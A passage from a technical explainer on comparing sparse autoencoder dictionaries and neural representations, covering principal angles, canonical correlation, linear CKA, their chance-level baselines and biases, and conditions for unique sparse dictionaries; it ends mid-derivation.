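Principal angles depend only on the two spans. Reversing, rescaling or duplicating a decoder direction doesn't change them, and neither does replacing all the directions with linear combinations that have the same span. This makes the measure robust to feature splitting. If a broad direction is a linear combination of finer ones, it lies in their span, so the principal angle between it and that span is zero, however many finer directions there are.

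Principal angles are weak evidence about individual features because they depend only on the subspaces the features span. Infinitely many sets of 100 directions span the same 100-dimensional subspace, and most of these sets have no direction in common. The angles also don't reflect the constraint that SAE latent activations can't be negative. A subspace includes weighted sums with negative weights, which no SAE could produce.

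Unlike exact duplicates, near-duplicate latents can distort the principal angles between subspaces. Suppose two latents in a dictionary have directions with a cosine of 0.9999, which puts them less than one degree apart. They span a plane, with one dimension along their shared direction and the other along the tiny difference between them, which may be training noise. The computation gives both dimensions equal weight. Björck and Golub recommend computing the singular values of the matrix of directions and dropping dimensions whose singular values fall below a tolerance. Here the singular values are 1.41 and 0.01, so almost any sensible tolerance would drop the second dimension. With thousands of latents, the singular values may fall gradually, and then the choice of tolerance affects how many dimensions the subspace has.

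As with cosine similarity, rotating both activation spaces in the same way leaves the angles unchanged, but rotating only one changes them. In the three-dimensional example, turning B by 53 degrees around the shared line makes the planes coincide. Comparing independently trained models therefore requires a Procrustes rotation first.

Rescaling coordinates can also change principal angles. In the example, dividing the third coordinate of both dictionaries by 10 shrinks the second angle from 53 degrees to 8. The zero angle remains because subspaces that share a direction still share one after any invertible linear transformation of the whole space.

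### Overcomplete dictionaries span everything

Principal angles between full dictionaries are useless for comparing most SAEs, because overcomplete dictionaries normally span the whole activation space, which makes every angle zero. A GPT-2 dictionary of 16,384 latents would have the same angles with 16,384 random vectors as with another GPT-2 dictionary.

Reducing the dictionaries to somewhat fewer than d dimensions doesn't solve the problem. Two subspaces of dimensions p and q span at most d dimensions, so if p + q is greater than d, they share at least p + q − d dimensions, and each shared dimension gives one zero angle. In a 768-dimensional space, two 500-dimensional subspaces have at least 232 zero angles out of 500, regardless of which features span them.

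A small part of a dictionary can also span the whole space. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 from different seeds and called a latent unstable if a similar direction appeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs. About 10% of latents were unstable, which is roughly 1,600 latents in d = 768 dimensions and probably enough to span the space. They also computed the effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of vectors uses substantially. It was 59–65% of d for the unstable latents and about 80% for the stable ones. To compare subspaces across seeds, they kept only the leading directions of each set.

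An analyst therefore has to select a subset of latents or the k most prominent directions of the decoder. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, for example, keeps 256 directions from dictionaries of 16,384 latents in 3,584 dimensions.

Selecting latents gives the subspace a clear meaning, such as the span of all the latents that are active on Python code. The selection must not use the similarity that the angles are meant to measure. If a researcher picks the 100 latents in each dictionary with the best cosine matches in the other, small principal angles are almost guaranteed.

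### What the top k directions represent

The usual way to find prominent directions is a singular value decomposition of the decoder matrix D. The first singular direction is the unit vector q with the largest value of

Σ (q · d_i)²

where d_i is the decoder direction of latent i and the sum covers all F latents. The second is the best vector perpendicular to the first, and so on. The top k singular directions span the k-dimensional subspace that lies closest to the decoder directions overall.

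A small change in the dictionary can drastically alter the subspace spanned by its top k singular directions. For example, one dictionary has directions in the plane at 0, 59 and 121 degrees. The sum of squared cosines is 1.53 for the horizontal axis and 1.47 for the vertical axis, so the top singular direction is horizontal. A second dictionary has directions at 0, 61 and 119 degrees. The two sums are swapped, so its top singular direction is vertical. Every latent has a counterpart within two degrees, but the principal angle for k = 1 is 90 degrees. For k = 2, both angles are zero.

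This happens whenever the kth and (k+1)th singular values are nearly equal. In the extreme case that Shi and colleagues describe, DDᵀ is F/d times the identity, so all the singular values are equal and there are no top directions. It helps to plot the singular values and look for a clear drop before choosing k.

Because every decoder direction has length one, dead latents count as much as live ones in this sum too. Suppose 70% of a dictionary of 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions are dead and have random directions. The dead latents then contribute between about 8 and 24 to the sum, depending on q, while the live latents contribute 6.4 on average. Unless the live latents are strongly concentrated, the dead latents' random starting weights will help determine which directions reach the top k. Removing dead latents first avoids this problem.

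The singular directions of a decoder also differ from the directions along which activations vary most. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 70–99.9% of the activation variance in the middle layers of ten language models, because of a few extremely large values at particular coordinates and tokens. Their SAEs had four latents per dimension, so the squared cosines between a direction and all the latents sum to about 4 on average. A latent that points exactly along the dominant direction adds only 1 to that direction's sum. Nine of the ten dictionaries had at most one latent close to the dominant direction, along with several dozen that were partly aligned with it. The direction with most of the variance could therefore be missing from the decoder's top k singular directions.

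Multiplying each decoder direction by its latent's root-mean-square activation before the decomposition accounts for activity and gives dead latents no weight. But in the models that Delisle and Tan studied, the dominant direction would probably come first in any SAE that reconstructs activations well. Two SAEs trained on the same layer would then share this direction even if they had few latents in common. The weighted version shows whether most of the two dictionaries' output lies in the same subspace, while the unweighted version shows whether their decoder directions are concentrated in the same subspace.

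### The angles between unrelated subspaces

Any result for a chosen k needs a comparison with chance. Let U be a fixed k-dimensional subspace, and let V be a random one with every orientation equally likely. Take a unit vector in U and write it in coordinates whose first k axes span V. Each squared coordinate averages 1/d, as for a single random cosine. The projection onto V keeps k of the d coordinates, so the squared length of the projection averages k/d. This holds for every unit vector in U, which gives

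chance level of the mean squared cosine = k/d

If the subspaces have different dimensions p and q, with p the smaller, the chance level is q/d.

The individual angles are also predictable. As k and d grow with a fixed ratio, the squared cosines follow a known curve, the Wachter distribution. From the formula that Bykhovskaya and Gorin give, the squared cosines for two k-dimensional subspaces with k at most d/2 range from 0 to

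4 (k/d) (1 − k/d)

For k = 100 and d = 1,000, the upper end of the squared cosines is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. The largest cosine is its square root, 0.6, so the smallest angle is about 53 degrees. The mean angle over the whole distribution is about 74 degrees.

Unrelated 100-dimensional subspaces of a 1,000-dimensional space produce a first principal angle of 53 degrees, even though two random vectors in that space are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular. The first principal angle is smaller because it is the minimum angle between any combination of the 100 directions in one subspace and any combination of the 100 in the other.

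The chance level changes greatly with k. For d = 1,000, the approximate values are:

| k | Mean squared cosine by chance | Smallest angle | Mean angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 79° | 85° |
| 100 | 0.10 | 53° | 74° |
| 250 | 0.25 | 30° | 63° |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0° | 45° |
| 750 | 0.75 | 0° | 21° |

In the last row, at least 500 of the 750 angles must be zero. *Dominant subspace and low-rank approximations from block Krylov subspaces* (2021) uses the fact that the positive angles between two subspaces equal those between their orthogonal complements. The other 250 angles therefore behave like those for k = 250 and average 63 degrees, so the mean of all 750 is 21 degrees.

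A mean angle of 63 degrees equals the mean angle expected by chance at k = 250, but is far below it at k = 100. Because the chance angle falls as k grows, a reported increase in alignment between two dictionaries with larger k is informative only after subtracting the chance level at each k.

The mean squared cosine varies very little between random pairs of subspaces. For k = 100 and d = 1,000, its standard deviation is about 0.0013, so a value of 0.11 is nearly eight standard deviations above chance. The overlap is still slight, because on average 89% of the squared length of a vector in one subspace lies outside the other. A test against chance can therefore show that two subspaces are related without showing that they are similar.

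As with maximum cosine similarity, assuming that all orientations are equally likely can set the baseline too low. If two otherwise unrelated 100-dimensional subspaces both lie in the same 500 of the 1,000 dimensions, the chance level of the mean squared cosine is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the smallest angle is about 37 degrees instead of 53. The control that matches the mean and covariance of the decoder directions fails for top singular directions. These depend only on DDᵀ, so random vectors that match DDᵀ would have nearly the same top k subspace as the real dictionary. If the subspaces come from selected latents, a better control is random subsets of the same size from the same dictionaries.

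### The link to canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) applies the same mathematics to activations. Suppose we run n inputs through two models and record their activations in matrices X and Y, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. Each column is a vector in an n-dimensional space with one axis per input. If we subtract each column's mean from its entries, the cosine between two columns is their correlation.

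The columns of X and the columns of Y each span a subspace of this space of inputs. The cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces are the canonical correlations. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation between a weighted sum of X's coordinates and a weighted sum of Y's. Bykhovskaya and Gorin trace these ideas to Camille Jordan in 1875 and Harold Hotelling in 1936.

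Comparing subspaces in the space of inputs removes the need for shared coordinates, so the models can have different numbers of dimensions as long as they process the same inputs. Rotating one model's activation space doesn't affect the principal angles, because it leaves the span of the columns unchanged. The same is true of any other invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions a thousandfold. CCA therefore gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as one with nearly all of it. Some researchers drop the low-variance directions before applying CCA, which means choosing k again.

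The full-span problem also occurs here, with the number of inputs in place of d. If two layers have 4,096 dimensions each and we use 5,000 inputs, more than 3,000 canonical correlations are normally exactly 1, whatever the models have learned. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) notes that for independent data, the upper limit of the squared correlations is below 1 only if the two dimensions add up to less than the number of samples. Comparing the codes of two SAEs with 65,536 live latents each would take more than 131,000 inputs just to avoid guaranteed perfect correlations.

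Even with enough inputs to avoid this, the baseline can be high. Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulated two independent datasets with 100 and 150 variables and 500 samples. All the true correlations were zero, but their formula puts the squared sample canonical correlations between about 0.01 and 0.75.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) estimates the baseline by shuffling the rows of one matrix, so that each activation is paired with the wrong input, and recomputing the score many times. Shuffling keeps the internal structure of both representations and breaks only the link between them. This method has no equivalent for a decoder's latents, because shuffling them doesn't change their span.

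The choice of k can also affect findings in the space of inputs. In *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2021) compared image classifiers, autoencoders and self-supervised networks trained on the same images, using only the top singular vector of each network's feature matrix (k = 1). The cosines between these vectors were close to 1, and they concluded that the networks have a common principal subspace. But they found no consistent pattern for the second, third and later singular vectors. Their results support one shared direction, which held more than half of the variance in the network they examined, but provide little evidence about the rest of the space.

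## Linear CKA on activations, codes and decoder matrices

Linear CKA also compares two models on the same inputs, but unlike CCA, it weights each direction by its variance. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for neural networks. Linear CKA equals the RV coefficient, which statisticians introduced in 1976.

### Definition and a small example

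Suppose we run the same n inputs through two models and record the activations in matrices X and Y, with one row per input. Linear CKA then takes three steps:

1. Subtract each column's mean from its entries, so that both average activations are zero.
2. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which both have n rows and n columns. Entry (i, j) of K is the dot product of the first model's activations on inputs i and j, and measures how similar that model makes them.
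3. Treat K and L as two lists of n² numbers and compute the cosine between them:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / (√(Σ K_ij²) √(Σ L_ij²))

The numerator also equals the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX, so CKA is never negative. It is 1 if K and L are proportional. The word "linear" refers to the dot product in step 2. Other versions use a similarity that decreases with distance, and Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from the linear and distance-based versions in most of their experiments.

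For example, let model A's activations on four inputs be (5, 3), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (3, 2). Subtracting their mean, (3, 3), leaves (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Let model B's activations be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), which already have mean zero. Linear CKA compares the two 4 × 4 matrices of dot products between inputs. In model A's matrix, inputs 1 and 2 each have a dot product of 4 with themselves and −4 with each other. For inputs 3 and 4, these values are 1 and −1. Model B's matrix has the same values with the two pairs swapped, and all other entries in both matrices are zero. The products of matching entries sum to 32, and each matrix's squared entries sum to 68, so CKA is 32/√(68 × 68) = 32/68 = 0.47.

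Model B's coordinates are model A's with the first halved and the second doubled. The canonical correlations are therefore both 1, and if the models share coordinates, the principal angles between their activation subspaces are both zero. CKA is much lower because inputs differ most along one coordinate in model A and along the other in model B.

Kornblith and colleagues also write CKA in terms of principal components. Let u_i be a unit vector with n entries, proportional to the inputs' positions along X's ith principal component, and let λ_i be the sum of the squares of those positions. Let v_j and μ_j be the same for Y. Then

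CKA = Σ λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)² / (√(Σ λ_i²) √(Σ μ_j²))

where the sum in the numerator covers every pair of components. In the example, the λs are 8 and 2 and the μs are 2 and 8, which gives (8 × 2 + 2 × 8)/68 = 0.47 again. Setting every λ and μ to 1 would give the mean squared canonical correlation instead, if both models have the same number of dimensions.

Because CKA is a cosine, two representations that each have a CKA of 0.9 with a third can have a CKA as low as 0.62 with each other.

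### What leaves the score unchanged

Linear CKA doesn't change if we rotate or reflect either model's activation space, multiply all of one model's activations by the same number, or add the same vector to all of them. The two spaces can also have different numbers of dimensions.

Stretching some directions more than others changes the CKA score, and so does copying a feature. If model A had four identical copies of its second coordinate, λ_2 would rise from 2 to 8 and CKA from 0.47 to 0.86, although the copies would add no information.

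Kornblith and colleagues accept that the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map, just as they can undo a rotation, but they give two reasons why a similarity measure shouldn't ignore all such maps. First, a measure that ignores them can't tell apart full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as inputs, which is the full-span problem CCA has. Second, the scale of a direction is meaningful in practice, because networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components and gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions.

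A similarity measure that is unchanged by rotations, reflections and unequal stretching along the axes is unchanged by every invertible linear map, because every such map is a rotation or reflection, followed by a stretch along the axes, followed by another rotation or reflection.

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture from different starting weights, then checked how often each measure rated a layer as most similar to the layer at the same depth in another network. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4–15.1% for several versions of CCA. This advantage mostly disappeared on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. For residual activations in small translation models, linear CKA identified the right layer 73.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the mean squared canonical correlation. Finding the right layer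 is also a much coarser task than finding shared features.

Because CKA ignores rotation, it can equal 1 when cosine similarity and principal angles show no similarity. Suppose one layer's activations have the form (a, b, 0, 0), and a second layer has the same values in the other two coordinates, (0, 0, a, b). The dot product between any two inputs' activations is the same in both layers, so CKA is 1. The two activation subspaces are perpendicular, so both principal angles are 90 degrees. If we train an SAE on each layer and drop dead latents, the decoder directions of one will be perpendicular to those of the other, so the maximum cosine similarity will be zero. The layers contain the same information about the inputs, but anything that reads only the first two coordinates will get zeros from the second layer.

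### Activations, codes and decoder matrices are different inputs

Researchers apply linear CKA to raw activations, to SAE codes and to decoder matrices, and the score has a different meaning in each case.

CKA on raw activations doesn't involve the SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same layer take the same activations as input, so this score is exactly 1 even if they share no latents. CKA between their reconstructions would also be close to 1 if both SAEs reconstruct well.

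When CKA is applied to codes, each row of the matrix is an input and each column is a latent. CKA then measures how closely the two SAEs' codes agree on which inputs are similar. The order of the latents doesn't matter, and dead latents have no effect because their columns contain only zeros. Both SAEs must process the same inputs, so comparing two language models that split text into different tokens requires a common unit, such as the sentence.

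Codes and activations can give different similarities for the same two inputs. Leaving aside the offset b_dec and the reconstruction error, inputs with codes z and z′ have activations Dz and Dz′. Their dot product is

zᵀ (DᵀD) z′

where the entries of DᵀD are the cosines between decoder directions. The dot product of the codes is only zᵀz′. It counts the latents that are active on both inputs and leaves out the interference between overlapping directions. Two models with identical codes can therefore have a CKA below 1 on their activations, if their features overlap in different ways.

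Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found evidence that removing this interference matters. They trained TopK SAEs on the embeddings of many image and text models, and an image model's codes were often more similar to a text model's codes than the two models' embeddings were. In their account, models represent the same attributes for each input but differ in how strongly they represent each one, in how the attributes' directions overlap, and in noise. Switching to codes removes the overlap but leaves the differences in strength.

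Those differences can dominate the score. A latent that is active at strength 1 on half of all inputs has a variance of 0.25, while one that is active at strength 1 on one input in a thousand has a variance of 0.001. Since CKA depends on squared variances, the frequent latent has as much weight as about 60,000 rare ones. If two SAEs each have 16,384 latents and share only the frequent one, and the rest are rare, independent and unrelated between the SAEs, their codes would have a CKA of 0.79. Strength matters even more than frequency, because doubling a latent's activations multiplies its variance by 4 and its weight by 16.

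Dividing each live latent's activations by their standard deviation would give all latents equal weight, even one that is active on only three inputs, and unrelated codes would score higher by chance.

Feature splitting also changes the similarities between inputs. A sentence about cats and one about dogs have similar codes if they share a latent for animals, but their codes may share no active latents once that latent has split. If a rare latent splits into k latents that are active on equally many inputs and never together, the CKA between the old and new codes for that latent alone is 1/√k, which is also the cosine between a broad direction and each of k perpendicular finer ones. If the latent instead splits into two identical copies, each half as strong, its contribution to every dot product halves, so it has less weight relative to the rest of the dictionary.

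### The score of unrelated decoder matrices

As in the example in the plane, putting two decoder matrices into the CKA formula treats the d coordinates as if they were inputs. If we skip the centring step, which makes little difference here, the formula becomes

CKA = Σ (a_i · b_j)² / (√(Σ (a_i · a_j)²) √(Σ (b_i · b_j)²))

where a_i and b_j are the decoder directions and each sum covers all F² pairs. The numerator contains every cosine between the dictionaries, not just the best matches.

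The chance level follows from this formula; the calculation here is original, not taken from a published study. Two random directions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, so the numerator is about F²/d. Each sum in the denominator contains F pairs of a direction with itself, with a cosine of 1, and about F² other pairs. It comes to about F + F²/d. Therefore

chance level ≈ (F²/d) / (F + F²/d) = F / (F + d)

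For F = 16,384 and d = 768 this is 0.96. Two unrelated random dictionaries of this size look almost identical.

Two published formulas for the chance level of CKA on ordinary data agree with this. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) quote an approximation for random matrices from earlier work, which gives F/(F + d + 1) when we treat coordinates as samples. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a formula for the exact average over random pairings of inputs, which also gives 0.96 for matrices of this shape.

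CKA therefore ranges only from 0.96 for unrelated dictionaries to 1 for identical ones. If half of the latents had an exact counterpart and the rest were random, the numerator would increase by F/2, and CKA would be 0.98. The chance value has a standard deviation of only about 0.0001, so even a tiny excess over it can be statistically significant. As with maximum cosine similarity, the chance level is even higher if both dictionaries are concentrated in the same parts of the space.

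One could instead transpose the matrices, so that the rows are latents. CKA then compares the cosines within one dictionary to the cosines within the other, and row i of one matrix must correspond to row i of the other. Without a matching step first, even two copies of the same dictionary with their latents in different orders score only about d/(F + d), the chance level for this orientation:

| Dimensions (d) | Latents (F) | Chance level, coordinates as rows | Chance level, latents as rows |
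|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 768 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 3,584 | 16,384 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 65,536 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

A decoder CKA of 0.9 could therefore be below chance or far above it, depending on which way round the matrices were.

With coordinates as rows, CKA also loses its most useful property, invariance to rotations of a model's activation space. Such a rotation replaces D with QD, which changes DDᵀ and usually the score. Replacing D with DR, where R is a rotation of the F-dimensional space of latents, does leave the score unchanged. But R mixes latents together, and a comparison of features should detect such mixing.

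### Bias when dimensions outnumber inputs

CKA on activations or codes has a similar problem when there are few inputs. Murphy and colleagues compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with independent random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. The score rose with the number of columns. The approximation they quote gives about 0.07 for 10 columns and 0.71 for 250,000. If both matrices have many more columns than rows, the score approaches 1.

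The bias comes from the diagonals of K and L. Each input's similarity to itself is positive in both models, so these entries raise the score even if the models' similarities between different inputs are unrelated. In high dimensions, the vectors for different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the diagonal entries account for most of each matrix's magnitude.

Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero. With K̃ and L̃ for the resulting matrices, before any centring, and **1** for a column of n ones, it replaces the numerator with

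H(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · **1**ᵀK̃L̃**1** / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

and divides by √(H(K, K) H(L, L)). The last two terms in the brackets do the work of centring. The average for unrelated representations is zero, and individual scores can be slightly negative. Shi, Han and colleagues show that the standard deviation over random pairings of the inputs is about √2/n, or 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs.

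They also show that the chance level of ordinary CKA depends on the number of dimensions the data effectively use:

chance level = √(P_A P_B) / (n − 1), where P = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

P, the participation ratio, equals the number of dimensions if all have the same variance, and is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance. With 10,000 inputs, two representations with a participation ratio of 50 score 0.005 by chance, however wide the models are. Two sets of independent random activations with equal variance in 4,096 dimensions score 0.29. In the example with four inputs, both participation ratios are 1.47 and the chance level is 0.49, so the CKA of 0.47 is no evidence of similarity.

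Murphy and colleagues show how the bias can mislead. They compared brain recordings of people looking at pictures with two image classifiers' activations on the same pictures. For MEG recordings, ordinary CKA was as high with the pictures shuffled as with them in the correct order. For fMRI, it was only slightly higher with the correct order. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly ordered fMRI data.

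Repeating the measurement on other inputs doesn't reveal this bias, because it is roughly the same for all subsets of the same size. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA between image models was stable over 500 random subsets of 10,000 images, but this stability doesn't show that the bias was small.

### Calibration against shuffled inputs

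Gröger and colleagues use their shuffled baseline to correct any similarity measure. From the scores for the correct pairing and 200 random ones, they find the threshold τ that only about 5% exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw CKA of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. In their tests, calibrated CKA closely matched the debiased version.

Gröger and colleagues used this calibration to test the claim that image and language models become more alike as they improve. On 1,024 image–caption pairs, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of whether the models agree on each input's nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

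Shi, Han and colleagues dispute the second half of this conclusion. For each pair of models, Gröger and colleagues had taken the highest CKA over all pairs of layers and calibrated that maximum. The pair of layers with the highest chance level then sets the threshold, but it may not be the pair with the highest score. In the LLaMA-1 family, this procedure changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. At a fixed layer, calibrated CKA kept the sign of its trend in all four families tested, and debiased CKA changed little under calibration. Some of these families had only three sizes, so the trends are weak evidence either way, but the objection to the procedure doesn't depend on them.

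Bangachev and colleagues question whether chance explains why wider models have higher CKA. They found that the directions in wider models' dictionaries overlap less, which would make the models' similarities between inputs agree more for a reason other than chance. Both chance and this reduced overlap can raise the raw score in wider models.

If the layers of the two SAEs are chosen in advance, the dispute about maxima doesn't arise, and either correction works. Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, but tokens from the same document resemble each other. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data need a restricted shuffle that preserves the groups.

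### Outliers and groups of inputs that move

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving some of the inputs' activations can make CKA very low. Take a set of activations with mean zero and a copy in which one input, x, has moved far away. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

(‖x‖² / average ‖x_i‖²) × √P / (n − 1)

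where P is the participation ratio of the original. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and a point of typical length, the limit is 0.001, although 9,999 of the 10,000 activations are identical.

Moving a group of activations has a similar effect at much shorter distances. Davari and colleagues took a classifier's activations on 10,000 training images and shifted some of them without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell quickly towards zero, yet one linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90% accuracy. They also retrained a network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers, and gave its first and last layers a high CKA while accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%.

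High scores can be misleading too. The early layers of a trained classifier had fairly high CKA with those of both an untrained network and a network trained on random labels, although their filters looked completely different.

These results show that a low CKA doesn't prove that two models work differently, and that a high one doesn't prove that they have learned the same features. They don't show that CKA is usually wrong on ordinary networks, because most of the changes were deliberate and a single point had to move thousands of units to bring the score down. Davari and colleagues write that they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA itself, and they recommend using several measures together. One can also argue that a large shift is a real difference in geometry, even if it has no effect on the next layer.

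In language models, however, outliers occur naturally, such as the extremely large activations that Delisle and Tan studied. Computing CKA with and without the tokens where these outliers occur would show how much of the score depends on them.

### High-variance directions

Even without outliers, a few directions can determine the score. Suppose one direction holds 70% of the variance in two models and matches perfectly, while the other 30% is spread evenly over 100 directions that have nothing in common. The squared variance of the first direction is 0.49, and those of the others sum to 0.0009, so CKA is 0.998. The dominant directions that Delisle and Tan found hold at least 70% of the variance.

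Debiasing and calibration don't help here, because the dominant direction really is shared. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing low-variance principal components hardly changed CKA, even when the removal made a classifier trained on the activations much less accurate. An SAE can have a latent for a feature that accounts for little variance, so CKA on activations is a poor guide to whether such features match.

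Kornblith and colleagues chose this weighting on purpose. According to *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Harvey and colleagues showed in 2024 that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts from two representations agree, averaged over a range of tasks. A high CKA is therefore evidence that many linear readouts would behave alike, but the readout for one low-variance feature could still differ completely.

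### How the three measures respond to changes

The table shows how each measure responds to a change in one of the two models or SAEs being compared. Principal angles are between the spans of chosen latents, and decoder CKA uses matrices whose rows are coordinates.

| Change | Maximum cosine similarity | Principal angles | CKA on activations | CKA on codes | CKA on decoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
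| Rotating the activation space and its SAE | Changes | Change | Same | Same | Changes |
| Stretching some coordinates | Changes | Change | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Reordering latents | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Reversing a decoder direction | Changes | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Adding a copy of a latent | Mean can change | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Replacing latents with mixtures that have the same span | Changes | Same | Same | Changes | Usually changes |
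| Adding dead latents | Mean changes | Change if included | Same | Same | Changes |
| Making a latent's activations stronger | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Same |
| Moving one input far away, with the SAE fixed | Same | Same | Changes | Usually changes | Same |

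## Experiments in which the true features are known

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers can compare the similarity of two language-model dictionaries with the similarity expected by chance, but not with a known correct value. Synthetic data is made by adding up known directions, so researchers can check whether an SAE found those directions and whether a similarity measure gives a high score to two systems that contain the same features.

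### When a sparse dictionary is unique

The check makes sense only if the activations have a single correct dictionary, and overcomplete dictionaries can be ambiguous. In dictionary A from the example in the plane, the direction at 60 degrees is the sum of the directions at 0 and 120 degrees, so an activation along it can come from one active latent or from two. Allowing at most one active latent removes this ambiguity.

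*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) defines the spark of a dictionary as the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. The general condition for unique codes is that the spark is greater than 2k, in which case no two codes with at most k active latents each can produce the same activation. The difference between two such codes has at most 2k nonzero entries, so if they produced the same activation, the directions for those entries would be linearly dependent. Dictionary A has a spark of 3, so its codes are unique for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

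*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies a theorem by Hillar and Sommer to the harder case in which the SAE also has to learn the dictionary. Two dictionaries of F directions are identical, apart from the order and scale of their directions, if both have a spark above 2k, both reproduce the same activations exactly with at most k latents active at a time, and the data contain enough well-chosen combinations of features. The theorem guarantees this with k × C(F, k)² activations, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of F. That is 940,800 activations for 16 latents with 3 active, and more than 10¹⁹⁴ for 4,096 latents with 40 active. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

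Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible, so researchers often use its coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. The spark exceeds 2k whenever (2k − 1)μ is less than 1. By the Welch bound, 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.033, so this test can guarantee uniqueness for at most 15 active latents. Codes can still be unique when the test fails, since random directions in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769, which is enough for 384 active latents.

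But the spark accounts only for exact dependence. If some directions are nearly dependent, very different codes can give almost the same activation, and an SAE that reconstructs imperfectly could learn any of them. The restricted isometry property also rules out near dependence. It requires the squared length of Dz to lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the squared length of z, for some small δ and every sufficiently sparse z.

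### Why trained SAEs may not meet the conditions

Song and colleagues prove that a TopK SAE satisfies the spark condition if it reconstructs its training data perfectly and every possible code with at most k active latents occurs for some training input. If two codes decoded to the same activation, the encoder would have to return both for a single input. But no finite dataset contains every code, and SAEs trained on real activations leave some reconstruction error.

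*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes further obstacles. Because latent activations can't be negative, SAEs often learn pairs of nearly opposite directions, and a dictionary with an exactly opposite pair has a spark of 2. Feature splitting can lower the spark too, since a dictionary that contains a broad direction and two finer directions that add up to a multiple of it has a spark of at most 3. The usual one-step encoder may also be too simple to find the best sparse code.

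Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary may not determine which latents activate. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. They also prove that independently trained SAEs learn nearly the same dictionary and codes if their reconstruction error is small enough, the latents occur in varied combinations, and a version of the restricted isometry property holds for the combinations that occur in the data.

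Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs on activations made from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with both positive and negative strengths. Ordinary TopK SAEs trained from different seeds had a mean matched cosine of only 0.61. Allowing negative latent activations raised this to 0.94, but the matched latents still often fired on different inputs. The number of matched latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either was 0.49. Replacing the encoders with a slower search for the best sparse code raised this overlap to 0.91 without changing the dictionaries, so most of the disagreement came from the encoders.

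On synthetic data, combining an encoder that refines its output over five steps with a training penalty for poorly separated directions raised both the cosine and the overlap above 0.99. On Pythia-160M, however, adding the five-step encoder lowered the matched cosine from 0.86 to 0.80. A method that works on synthetic data may therefore fail on a language model, whose activations may not be sums of a few fixed directions.

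### Linear CKA between systems with identical features

In *Measuring the Representational Alignment of Neural Systems in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) calculated the linear CKA between two systems that contain exactly the same features but encode them along different directions. Each system turns a list z of n feature strengths into an m-dimensional activation y = Az, where m is less than n. Column i of A is the direction of feature i. The feature strengths are uncorrelated and have mean zero and equal variance.

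As with an SAE's decoder, A affects the dot products between activations, and therefore CKA, only through the matrix G = AᵀA of dot products between feature directions. With many inputs, the average of zzᵀ approaches the identity, and CKA between systems a and b approaches

tr(G_a G_b) / √(tr(G_a²) tr(G_b²))

This is the cosine similarity between the two matrices, treated as lists of numbers. It is 1 if the features overlap in the same way in both systems, as when one system is a rotated copy of the other.

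Now suppose the two systems choose their directions independently, so that the entries of A_a and A_b are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected values are:

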